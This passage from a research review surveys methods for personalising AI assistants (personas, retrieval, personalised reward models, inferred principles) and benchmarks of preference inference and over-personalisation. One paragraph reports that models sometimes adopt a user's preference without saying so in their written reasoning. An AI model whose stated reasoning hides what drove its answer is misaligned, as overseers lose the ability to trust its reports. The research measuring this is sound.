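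A rule about categories is easy to put into words. For example, "Files election stories under politics, even when they feature celebrities" covers many future articles. Rating habits are harder to summarise. Suppose one reviewer gives four stars to anything that works and keeps five for a pleasant surprise, while another gives five to anything that works and takes off one for a scratch. "Generally positive, but notices defects" describes both, but three of each reviewer's old reviews of similar products, with their stars, show the difference.

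The persona has room for only a few such details, such as that the user gives three stars to a defective but usable product. Removing the persona's examples raised the rating error from 0.455 to 0.490, more than removing any other part did. On news, removing the decision rules reduced accuracy the most, from 0.745 to 0.700.

However, lost numbers may not explain the whole gap. The persona is the same for every request, whereas retrieval picks reviews similar to the new one. In the original LaMP experiments, a user's past reviews helped only if they were similar to the new one. Yoon and colleagues didn't test random reviews from the same user, so their comparison can't separate the harm of summarising from the benefit of choosing relevant reviews. Combining the persona with retrieved reviews gave an error of 0.335, worse than five retrieved reviews alone.

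More history didn't always help. On news, the model did worse with the whole profile than with three retrieved items, perhaps because the irrelevant items distracted it. A persona uses fewer tokens per request than five retrieved items, but writing it takes tokens too. If the model reads the full 18,800 tokens once and then saves 250 on each request, it breaks even after about 75 requests.

The MUSE study also found that retrieved examples beat personas on ratings, but these results probably aren't independent support for it. The two papers have no researchers in common, but Byrne and colleagues include PersonaLink among their baselines and refer to a "sibling" study on whether to distil or retrieve. Nine methods appear in both papers, and all 18 of their accuracy and rating-error scores agree to three decimal places. Yoon and colleagues describe their model as having about 7 billion parameters,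 while Byrne and colleagues name Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion. Two different models are very unlikely to produce 18 identical scores, so at least one description is likely to be wrong. It is safest to assume that both papers report the same set of baseline measurements.

Byrne and colleagues add intervals for those measurements. For news, the intervals are nearly the same, at 0.685 to 0.805 for a plain persona and 0.705 to 0.820 for five retrieved items. For rating error, they do not overlap, at 0.370 to 0.535 for the persona and 0.220 to 0.355 for retrieval. The advantage of retrieval on ratings is therefore well established for this model and these 200 users, but it still needs a second experiment.

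### Inferring criteria from past questions

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), released in April, is another benchmark with a confusingly similar name. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, where each question has a list of things the person asking wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that meets these criteria and one written to avoid them. A reward model has to pick the answer that meets them.

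Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, 75.94% on questions about lifestyle and personal development. The model scored 75.5% on society and culture and 72.4% on arts and entertainment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 74%, and InternLM2-7B, a small open reward model, did about as well.

These models had no information about the user, so their scores show how well a model can do with general good sense alone. In one example, someone asks about a difficulty at work and the criteria include communicating with a supervisor, which most people would consider good advice for anyone. Given the user's profile and the true criteria, Gemini 3 Flash was right 97.8% to 99.1% of the time. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that general models can't guess.

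The benchmark does not purely test how well a model infers preferences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the answers, which may have helped it to recognise the intended one. The preferred answers were also better in general, with human raters giving them 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. A simple classifier given only how often each answer used words such as "the" and "of" identified the preferred one 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues present this as reassuring because it is well below the best scores, but it is also well above the 50% expected from guessing.

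Ma and colleagues then gave the reward models a profile of ten past posts by the same user, selected by an embedding retriever. The models were less accurate with these posts in the prompt than with no profile. Reward models are trained on requests and answers, so they process a profile full of old questions as part of the request. Even a model that can distinguish the two has to infer the user's current preferences from the profile, for example that somebody who once asked about quitting a job now wants practical steps.

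Ma and colleagues trained a separate model, called a planner, to read the profile and the new question and write down the likely criteria for the reward model to use. This consistently reversed the harm from adding the profile, and the reward model often scored higher than it did without one. But the planner learned from about 24,000 questions with known criteria, which an ordinary log of edits doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't need criteria from users, and it also improved more with a persona and criteria than with raw past choices.

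Raw examples predicted ratings better than a summary in PersonaLink's test, but did worse than written criteria in these two studies. This may be because the evidence resembled the prediction more closely in the rating test. A past review with its stars is an example of what the model has to produce, but when the evidence is a past question or a choice between two answers on another subject, the model first has to work out the preference behind it.

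Across five methods and three subject areas, training the reward models with profiles improved accuracy in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in only five of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Without profiles, the smaller model was often much more accurate than the larger one. As an ordinary reward model, it scored 69% to 71%, against 58% to 61% for the larger. Ma and colleagues conclude that size matters little for personalisation, but the larger model's lower scores could equally mean that the training settings suited it badly.

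The main limit is that each user has only one question, and the profile records what they asked about but not how they reacted to any answer, so methods that learn from past choices can't run as designed. Ma and colleagues had to train VPL, PAL, group preference optimisation and SynthesizeMe on Chatbot Arena and supply profiles or personas in place of the new users' choices. These methods scored from 49% to 68% on the larger model without a profile, but those scores don't show how well they would learn from a user's weekly edits.

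Accuracy on the benchmark also predicts usefulness only weakly. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, then ranked the models by how well the chosen answers met the users' criteria. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.26 with benchmark accuracy, compared with 0.09 for PersonalRewardBench, but with six models neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six at judging pairs of answers but the second-best at choosing from the 16.

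### Choosing among 64 drafts

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (September 2026), Ma and colleagues compared methods for choosing among a model's drafts. One was their small ranking network, which has no weights for individual users. In every test, the same model wrote 64 drafts with the user's profile in its prompt, and each method picked one. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the chosen draft overlaps with the user's own text.

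The strongest baseline was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned separately for each of the nine datasets, using the same kind of score as its target. It scored highest on all nine. The largest ranking network, with 30 million parameters, achieved 45% to 94% of the reward model's improvement over a single draft.

The ranking network is much faster, scoring 64 short drafts in 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 2.4 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. That speed assumes the system can reuse values computed while generating the drafts. The researchers' software recomputed them, which reduced the speedup to about 18-fold. Writing the drafts took another 0.65 seconds for short texts and about 11 seconds for long answers, so the whole method is much slower than the ranking step alone.

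They also compared the network with six personalised methods on XRec, which has explanations of why a person would like a product or place. Each personalised method got preference pairs from up to eight of the user's past interactions. PAL, VPL, PReF and LoRe used the same embeddings as the ranking network and had about the same number of parameters. These are averages over the Amazon, Yelp and Google parts of XRec:

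| Method | Overlap with the user's text |
|---|---|
| Group preference optimisation | 0.213 |
| VPL | 0.208 |
| Ranking network | 0.208 |
| PAL | 0.204 |
| PReF | 0.197 |
| LoRe | 0.195 |
| Judge, no persona | 0.170 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 0.168 |

In another test, Ma and colleagues gave each user somebody else's fitted weights or past choices, and no trained method's score changed by more than 0.0008. The ranking must therefore reflect how well the methods learned what users' explanations have in common, rather than how well they learned about individuals.

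Ma and colleagues think that the generator had already personalised the drafts, since it was given the profile before writing. All 64 drafts suited the user to some extent, so personal weights could add little. This would explain the contrast with P-GenRM, which lost seven or eight points when it used other people's histories, because the answers in PersonalRewardBench were generated without access to those histories. The preference pairs may also have contributed. In XRec, a program rather than a person labelled the draft with more overlap as preferred, and such labels from only eight interactions may reflect noise more than the user's taste. If the first explanation is right, an assistant that already has "short bullet points" in its prompt would gain little from a personalised reward model that chooses among its drafts.

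### Costs and results together

The accuracy figures in the table below are comparable only within the same benchmark. Most come from explicit choices or labels rather than behaviour such as edits. The cost entries exclude building the language model itself.

| Approach | Data needed | Cost per request | Cost per new user | Accuracy findings | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected past choices in the prompt | About 5–15 choices by the user | Reading every example again | Repeated trials to select examples | PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena: 62.0%, against 56.7% without user information | The evidence, but not the conclusion |
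| Persona | Enough history to summarise | About 250 tokens | One or more model calls | Close to retrieval on news categories, far behind on ratings; no help alone to a 70B judge | Yes |
| Retrieval | Past items similar to the request, ideally with the user's labels | A search and about 100 tokens per short item | Indexing the history | Best tested method on both of PersonaLink's tasks | The evidence, but not the conclusion |
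| Criteria written for each request | The user's history; a trained planner also needs thousands of known criteria | An extra model call or a longer answer | None beyond storing the history | Better than raw history in two studies | Yes |
| Unpersonalised reward model | Thousands of other people's choices | Writing and scoring several drafts | None | PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena: 71.5% | No |
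| Reward model with user weights or embeddings | Choices by many users and a few by the new one | Writing and scoring several drafts | Fitting a few weights or reading the choices once | 55–61% on Chatbot Arena with little training data; no gain from the right user's data on XRec | Mostly no |
| P-GenRM | Choices by many users and a few by the new one | Writing drafts and one or more evaluations | None beyond storing the choices | PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena: 73.4%, or 75.9% for the 8B version with 24 evaluations | Yes |
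| Small ranking network | Texts by many users, plus the new user's profile | Writing many drafts; scoring is nearly free | None | 45–94% of the gain from a fine-tuned 8B reward model | No |

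## Can systems handle preferences that depend on context or change?

The accuracy figures so far are averages over many choices, so an assistant can score well by always applying a user's most common preference. But the manager wants bullet points in project reports and warm prose in notes to her team, so the assistant has to find the preference that fits each request. If a new director insists on full paragraphs, the assistant has to detect that the manager's preference for reports has changed. And when the manager asks for a speech for a retirement party, it has to leave out the bullet points, even though she still likes them.

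### Finding the preference that fits

CIPHER looks for the relevant context by comparing embeddings. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find it by reading the history. The test uses 756 histories of conversations between invented users and an assistant, based on 252 personas. For each persona, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up eight "context factors", such as a person, a tool or an organisation, each with a preference that applies only when that factor is involved. One persona, a young cartographer in Barcelona, wants numbered sections and formal technical language in documents for an environmental agency, but bullet points and informal language in documents for a tech hub.

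Every conversation opens with a request that mentions the context but not the preference. GPT-4o, playing the user, compares each reply with the hidden preference and hints at what is wrong until a reply satisfies the preference. The model under test reads a history of eight such conversations and a new request, then must infer what the user will want. Two of the eight share the new request's context and reveal the preference that applies. In a third of the histories, two other conversations show the opposite preference in a similar context, as with the agency and the tech hub. In another third, two older conversations show that the user once wanted the opposite in the same context.

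To score a guess, GPT-4o splits it and the true preference into separate items and matches them, with half marks for partial matches. Precision is the share of the guessed items that are right, and recall is the share of the true items that the model found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the true preference has three items and a model guesses four, two of them right, its precision is 50%, its recall 67% and its F1 57%. The best of the ten models did about that well:

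| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision, relevant conversations only | F1, relevant conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.1% | 64.6% | 55.8% | 69.6% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.0% | 59.5% | 49.3% | 62.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 40.1% | 63.5% | 49.2% | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 52.1% | 43.0% | 57.1% | 65.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9% | 30.7% | 28.6% | 46.8% | 52.5% |

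Removing the irrelevant conversations raised F1 by about 20 to 30 points for most models, which means that much of the difficulty lay in picking the right context. Even with those conversations removed, no model's precision reached 70%, because the models kept adding preferences that the user didn't have.

Kim and colleagues read 50 of the worst guesses by each of two models and sorted them into four types of error. In the hypothetical examples below, the cartographer has asked for a document for the agency.

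| Error | Example of a wrong guess | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | "Informal bullet points", taken from the tech-hub conversations | 86% | 40% |
| Shallow inference | "Accurate maps", which anyone making this request would want | 10% | 50% |
| Vagueness | "A well-organised document", with no mention of numbered sections | 2% | 6% |
| Hallucination | "A Catalan translation", which nothing in the history suggests | 2% | 4% |

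DeepSeek-R1 usually reasoned about the history but used the wrong part of it, while Llama often used only the request. The models were much better at following a stated preference than at inferring one. When Kim and colleagues stated the true preference in the prompt, nine of the ten models scored between 8.7 and 9.7 out of 10 for following it. When the models had to infer it from the history, all ten scored between 4.8 and 7.7.

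These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a better guide to which steps are hard than to what today's models can do. The users are also invented, and their preferences are unusually specific. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) instead tests 54 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on implicit preferences in the daily records of 42 real users.

### Keeping a preference in view

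A model may also fail to use a preference because the user mentioned it long ago. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built the PrefEval benchmark to measure this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*. It has 1,000 preferences, each paired with a question to which a generic answer would probably conflict with the preference. For example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers insert up to 100,000 tokens of other people's unrelated chats between the preference and the question.

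Six older models followed 62–80% of users' explicitly stated preferences when the question came almost immediately afterwards. After ten exchanges of unrelated conversation, about 3,000 tokens, they followed only 10–17%. The information wasn't lost, since adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score to 99% at this length. At 103,000 tokens, the same reminder raised its score only from 8% to 55%, so by then the model was also having trouble finding the preference.

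Indirect preferences were harder to follow, even before conversations grew long. With no reminder and almost no intervening text, Claude 3 Sonnet respected 80% of stated preferences, 41% of those that users had shown by accepting or rejecting options, and 19% of those they had revealed while discussing something else.

Retrieving the five most similar past exchanges usually worked best. In a multiple-choice version of the test with 103,000 tokens of conversation, Claude 3 Sonnet chose the correct answer from four options 49% of the time without help, 74% with a reminder and 78% with retrieval. Asking it to criticise and revise its own answer lowered its accuracy to 37%. When the model couldn't recall the preference, it tended to invent one and switch to another option.

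Zhao and colleagues also tested newer models on one of the 20 topics, restaurants for travellers:

| Model | 10 exchanges | 10 exchanges, reminder | 300 exchanges | 300 exchanges, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| o4-mini | 23% | 98% | 2% | 54% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

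The newer models did far better once reminded, and some also did better without a reminder in short conversations. In long conversations, none got above 14% without a reminder. All of these models are now well behind the best ones.

A benchmark from March 2026 varies how indirectly users reveal what they want. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, gave 100 invented users ten preferences each and wrote conversations that express every preference in four ways. For the manager, these might be:

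- a direct statement: "I prefer bullet points"
- a mention of the same preference during a conversation about planning a meeting
- a hint through style: "Who reads a wall of text on a Friday afternoon?"
- experience over several conversations: she is happy with a prose summary at first, then reports that her team missed a deadline buried in one

Models scored lower when users expressed preferences indirectly than when they stated them directly. The drop was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which also scored well above the other five models. The others rarely used preferences however the user had expressed them, so their scores had less room to fall. Scores also depended on the distance from the last clue as well as the length of the history. With 142,000 tokens in total, models did worse when most of the unrelated text came after the last clue than when it was spread through the history.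 At that length, a reminder helped the GPT-5 models about as much as retrieval did, but at 247,000 tokens retrieval was better.

Guo and colleagues also found a weakness in multiple-choice tests. If a user dislikes something and three of the four options contain it, a model can pick the odd one out without any information about the preference. PrefEval's wrong options all conflict with the preference too, so Claude 3 Sonnet's 49% score without help may overstate how much it remembered.

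Each user also has three preferences that never appear in the history but follow from ones that do. For instance, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for environmental reasons may want eco-friendly cleaning products. All the models did worse on these preferences. Reminders helped, but the GPT-5 models still scored lower with a reminder than they did on the original preferences without one. The results come from single runs judged by Claude Sonnet 4, so small differences between models mean little.

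### Noticing a change

Most models did best on the CUPID histories in which a user's preference had reversed, even though these should have been the hardest. GPT-4o's F1 was 48.4% on these and 42.2% on the histories with no conflict. Kim and colleagues found that models favour recent conversations. The conversations that show the new preference always come after those that show the old one, so a model can get the right answer without detecting the change. The two models with the highest overall F1 did worse on the reversed histories than on those with no conflict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 58.6% to 54.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 51.9% to 47.4%, perhaps because they made more use of the older conversations and the outdated preferences in them.

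Zhao and colleagues found a similarly surprising result with two Claude 3 models. When a user stated a preference that contradicted an earlier one, the models followed the later preference more often than when it was the only one stated. They suspect that any extra mention of preferences draws a model's attention to them.

In both tests, the latest preference is always the right one. Real users also make exceptions. If the manager asks for paragraphs one Friday because a visiting client will read the report, a model that relies only on the most recent evidence will write paragraphs the next week too. To show that a model can recognise a change, a test would have to include both lasting reversals and exceptions like this one.

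### Preferences that no similar record reveals

In most of these tests, the history contains a conversation on much the same subject as the question. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on histories that contain only clues of a quite different kind. The benchmark, released in September 2026, has 3,504 invented people, each with two to four conversations about their work and hobbies.

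In one task, the conversations suggest a personality trait. The person then describes a distressing event, and the model must offer advice based on a coping strategy that psychologists associate with that trait. In the other task, the model must judge whether the person's job matches their leisure interests, using a standard system that sorts both into six types. The figures are averages over six models.

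| Method | Right coping strategy | Right judgement of job and interests |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Persona | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| Retrieval by shared words | 21.5% | 55.5% |
| Retrieval by meaning | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 18.0% | 84.0% |

Retrieval barely helped with coping strategies, since a search for text about distress won't find the chat about football that reveals someone's personality. The main obstacle, though, was that the models hadn't learned which strategies go with which traits. When Jiang and colleagues gave two fine-tuned models the person's trait, accuracy rose only from about 18% to between 21% and 22%. Adding step-by-step reasoning that stated the trait and its link to the strategy raised accuracy by 44 percentage points.

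The "right" strategy in this benchmark comes from average correlations between traits and strategies, not from anything the person asked for. Where several strategies fitted, GPT-5-mini picked one. A real person with the same trait might want different advice. Jiang and colleagues say that such links are at most a weak starting point for a new user and should never override what the user says. The low scores therefore show that models fail to learn a rule about people in general, which is less worrying than failing to learn what one person wants.

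### Leaving a preference unused

An assistant that has correctly inferred and remembered a preference can still apply it where it doesn't belong, which researchers call over-personalisation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models for this, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each of its 1,227 test pairs places the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. They can afford it in the first situation, but in the second they have only enough credit for the self-serve urn.

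The models answered each request twice, once by choosing from four replies and once by writing their own. When choosing, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs, depending on the model. When writing, they got both right in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%. Claude Opus 5 chose the right coffee from the list both times. But when writing its own reply, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

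The written test is strict, counting even implicit reliance on the preference as failure in the situation where it doesn't apply. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option based on the preference and one without it, although some users might find such answers helpful. These rules make the two success rates hard to compare directly. But even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it used the preference in both written answers at least 71.8% of the time.

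Shortening the list of stored memories from 16 to five didn't solve the problem. Telling models to consider separately whether a preference is true and whether it applies cut Claude Opus 5's wrong choices from 11.5% to 3.6%, but had less effect on what models wrote.

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, a study from September 2026, looked for the cause in four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They first asked each model only to label every stored preference "Apply" or "Suppress" for a given task. They then asked it to write the answer, and GPT-5.4 scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the answer reflected preferences that didn't belong there. These are the results on BenchPreS, a benchmark about which personal preferences suit formal communication:

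| Model | Irrelevant preferences labelled correctly | Leakage: answer only | Leakage: label, then answer in the same call | Leakage: label in a separate call first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

Gemma correctly identified nearly every irrelevant preference, but still applied almost all of them in its answers. Making it decide which preferences were relevant before answering largely fixed this. Deciding and answering in the same call hardly helped the smallest model, Ministral-3-8B, because having to write an answer changed its decisions. It labelled 84% of irrelevant preferences correctly when labelling was its only task, but only 19% when it also had to answer afterwards.

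Jang and colleagues measured this shift with a score that they read from the model just before it writes each label:

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress).

If these are the only two labels, a score of −2 means a 12% chance of "Apply". Telling Ministral-3-8B that it would have to answer the user next raised its average score by about 3, before it wrote any of the answer. A shift of that size would raise a score of −2 to 1, and the chance of "Apply" from 12% to 73%. Telling it to print a fixed phrase next, instead of an answer, hardly changed the score. The model gave relevant preferences higher scores than irrelevant ones about as reliably as before, so it could still tell them apart but was too likely to apply both. Subtracting the average shift before each label raised the share of irrelevant preferences that it labelled correctly from 15% to 71% on the test data.

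A separate call avoids the shift without access to the model's internal scores. For the manager, the assistant would first judge whether "bullet points" applies to a retirement speech, then write the speech with that verdict in its prompt. On BenchPreS, this did not noticeably reduce how well the answers followed the preferences that did apply. But the method depends on an accurate verdict. On another dataset, in which users only implied their preferences, the four models recognised 66% to 75% of the irrelevant ones. Leakage there stayed between 4.9 and 6.2 even with a separate call, and for the two Ministral models it was higher than when they labelled the preferences and answered in the same call.

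### Separating the person from the situation

*EpiPersona* addresses the problem earlier, when the system stores what it has learned. A single choice reflects both lasting traits and the circumstances of the moment, which the paper calls the episode. The method tries to store only the traits and take the circumstances from each new request.

The system infers a vector from each past choice to represent the likely reason for it. It then replaces that vector with the nearest codeword, one of a limited set of vectors that all users share. For example, if the codewords are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (0.8, 0.3) becomes (1, 0), and the remaining detail is lost. This loss is deliberate, because a small shared set has little room for details such as the subject of one report, so training should favour reasons that recur across people and tasks. Someone who picks the short answer at work and someone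 who picks blunt shopping advice might both get a codeword for efficiency.

The user's codewords then go into a model together with the new request. One version of EpiPersona writes a description of the user's preferences for that request, and an LLM judge uses the description to predict the user's choice. Another version scores the candidate answers directly. For the manager, a codeword for efficiency might lead to bullet points in a report and a short but friendly birthday message.

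The gains are small. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the first version predicted 59.4% of choices on PRISM, compared with 56.3% without user information and 57.5% for the best competing method. On Chatbot Arena it predicted 66.1%, compared with 64.4% without user information and 64.9% for the best competing method, but each of these Chatbot Arena figures has a margin of error of about four points. Replacing codewords with unrestricted vectors lowered accuracy to 57.6% on PRISM and 62.7% on Chatbot Arena, which suggests that the shared set of codewords helps accuracy.

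The more relevant test compares requests that resemble the user's past ones with requests that don't. EpiPersona scored 4.3 points lower on the dissimilar requests, while SynthesizeMe and another method that writes personas scored 17.8 and 14.4 points lower. EpiPersona was still only about five points ahead of the better of the two on dissimilar requests, so at least one of them must have beaten it on similar requests, by roughly five points or more. Discarding the details of past situations seems to help with new requests but hurt with familiar ones. The experiments didn't follow anyone over time, so they can't show whether the codewords capture lasting traits or just broad patterns in what people chose during a few conversations.

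## Can people read and correct what a system has inferred?

If an assistant stores an outdated preference or applies a valid one in the wrong context, the quickest fix may be for the user to read and correct the record. This works only if she can understand the record and her correction affects the next answer. Papers on personalisation often call a method interpretable after checking only one of these conditions.

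### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Suppose the system has stored "wants short bullet points" under the manager's name. Calling this record interpretable could mean any of four things:

- A person can read it. The manager understands the sentence.
- It is true of the user. She does want short bullet points.
- It drives the output. The summaries would look different without it.
- Editing it works as expected. If she changes "bullet points" to "paragraphs", the next summary has paragraphs and is still short.

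A record of inferred preferences can be easy to read and still be wrong, as about half of CIPHER's phrases were. A record can also improve a model's output for reasons other than accuracy. AlignXplore's descriptions helped one small judge model more than the users' true preferences did.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what drove its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) simulates an assistant that could infer a user's beliefs from emails, messages, browsing and notes. Models sometimes adopted the user's preference without mentioning it in their written reasoning. To find out whether a stored preference affects the answer, someone has to remove or change it and compare the outputs.

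| | Can a person read it? | Is it true of the user? | Does it drive the output? | Do edits work as expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Yes | Sometimes | Not always | Easy to make, but the effect needs testing |
| Retrieved examples | Yes, but not the preference behind them | True as a record of past behaviour | Often | Deleting one may change nothing |
| User embedding | No | Only its predictions can show this | It changes the scores, but may not improve them | A person can't tell which number to change |
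| Activation direction | Only through labels, which can be unreliable | Only weak evidence so far | Yes | The system can reverse or scale it, but not change one preference alone |

If five retrieved edits all turn paragraphs into bullets, deleting one probably won't change the reply. UPSHIFT's activation directions clearly affect replies, but other users' directions work nearly as well, so the effect is little evidence that a direction describes its own user.

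### Do personas match what people say they want?

Before they began chatting, PRISM participants wrote one or two sentences about what they most wanted from a language model. Ryan and colleagues used these statements to check SynthesizeMe's personas. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether a persona and its user's statement were a "strong match", and did the same for personas paired with the statements of randomly chosen users.

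Personas written by the 3-billion-parameter Llama model matched their own user's statement 26.5% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 56.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model. With the two larger models, random pairings of personas and statements matched 46–47% of the time. Correct pairings therefore matched more often than random ones by about 4 points with the 8-billion-parameter model and 9 or 10 points with the 70-billion-parameter model. Only the 70-billion-parameter model's difference was statistically significant.

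Most of the rise from 26.5% to 50.2% doesn't reflect better knowledge of individuals. With the smallest model, random pairings matched less than 26.5% of the time, so their match rate also rose by about 20 points or more. The larger models seem to write personas that suit more people. Ryan and colleagues' clusters of Chatbot Arena personas are consistent with this. The largest were "Analytical Depth", with 93 personas, and "Structured Information", with 82, while humour had only eight. A persona describing somebody who values clear, well-organised answers will fit many other people too.

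The gap shows that the largest model's personas contain some information about the right person, but not that 56% of them are accurate. If each persona either captures its user and always matches, or is no better than a stranger's, then only roughly 18% capture their user. The true share could be higher, because a persona may correctly describe something the user left out of a two-sentence statement. The check also doesn't test whether the persona affects predictions. On PRISM, the 70-billion-parameter judge was no more accurate with these personas alone than without them.

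### Turning choices into principles

A persona describes a user in one passage, which makes it hard to tell which parts explain her choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, instead extract a list of separate principles and test each one. They call the list a constitution, after constitutional AI, a method in which a language model gives feedback according to written principles. They look for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

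agreement(p, p_M(c)).

Here p stands for the recorded choices and p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes when told to follow c. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two coincide. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair, including the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more concise response".
2. A program groups similar principles by their embeddings.
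3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and either votes for a response or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top n.

As in SynthesizeMe, the testing is essential. Without steps 4 and 5, performance fell on every dataset that Findeis and colleagues tried.

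The ranking favours broad principles over more accurate ones. Suppose "prefer the shorter summary" applies to 18 of the manager's 20 choices and is right about 14 and wrong about 4, for a score of 10. "Prefer bullet points" applies to only 8 choices but is right about all of them, for a score of 8. A constitution limited to one principle would include the preference for shorter summaries and leave out the one for bullet points.

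The researchers reversed human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset to test whether a constitution can override a model's default preferences. GPT-4o wrote constitutions from 65 reversed pairs and used them to predict the choices in 65 others. Its predictions matched 66% of the reversed choices, compared with 27% without a constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance, so how far a readable list controls the output depends on the model that uses it. On the original choices, constitutions improved predictions little or not at all, because the models' default preferences already matched most of those choices.

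The evidence for individual users is much more limited. Findeis and colleagues wrote three-principle constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, one with nine recorded choices and the other with 12. Each constitution improved agreement with its own user's choices but transferred poorly to the other user. However, the test used the same choices that had produced the constitutions, so it can't show that the constitutions predict new choices.

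Findeis and colleagues also warn that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that anyone followed the principles. In Chatbot Arena and PRISM, choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with 57–58% of the choices to which it applied, though few people would say that's what they want.

### Finding features without guessing them first

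In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look for ways that responses differ, then ask which of those differences people prefer. For each pair of responses, they subtract one embedding from the other and pass the result to a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a long list of numbers as a set of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Theirs has 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair.

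GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". To test the description, a smaller model uses it to mark which response in each of 300 other pairs shows more of the feature. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects people's choices with

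P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length. Including length stops a feature from getting credit merely because longer answers contain more of it.

They tested the features in three ways. First, they predicted choices from the features alone and compared the results with an ordinary reward model's. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to one that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over seven datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the readable features kept about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

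The second check used 5,000 explanations that people had written for their own choices. An LLM judge found that 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. This gap is larger than in the persona check, but it is partly due to an easy comparison. Active features describe real differences between the two responses, and people usually mention a real difference when they explain a choice, so the features could match often without being the reason for the choice.

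Third, three outside researchers rated 47 features that predicted choices. They found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

Readable features also let a developer decide what to personalise. In the Community Alignment dataset, people varied most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most favoured lists, but an estimated 18% favoured paragraphs. Movva and colleagues gave each person their own weight for this feature alone, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, and AUC on new conversations rose by up to 1.1%. A system built this way could learn that the manager likes bullets without adapting to her politics.

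The researchers also used a feature to correct training data. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users tended to vote against answers that refused a request, often in favour of harmful ones. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and its other scores stayed about the same. The edit had the effect that the feature's description suggested, but it changed a model for everyone rather than one user's record.

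### Separating the shared part from the individual part

A factorised reward model such as LoRe gives each user a list of weights, but these mix what everyone wants with what sets this user apart. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split them. They write user u's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

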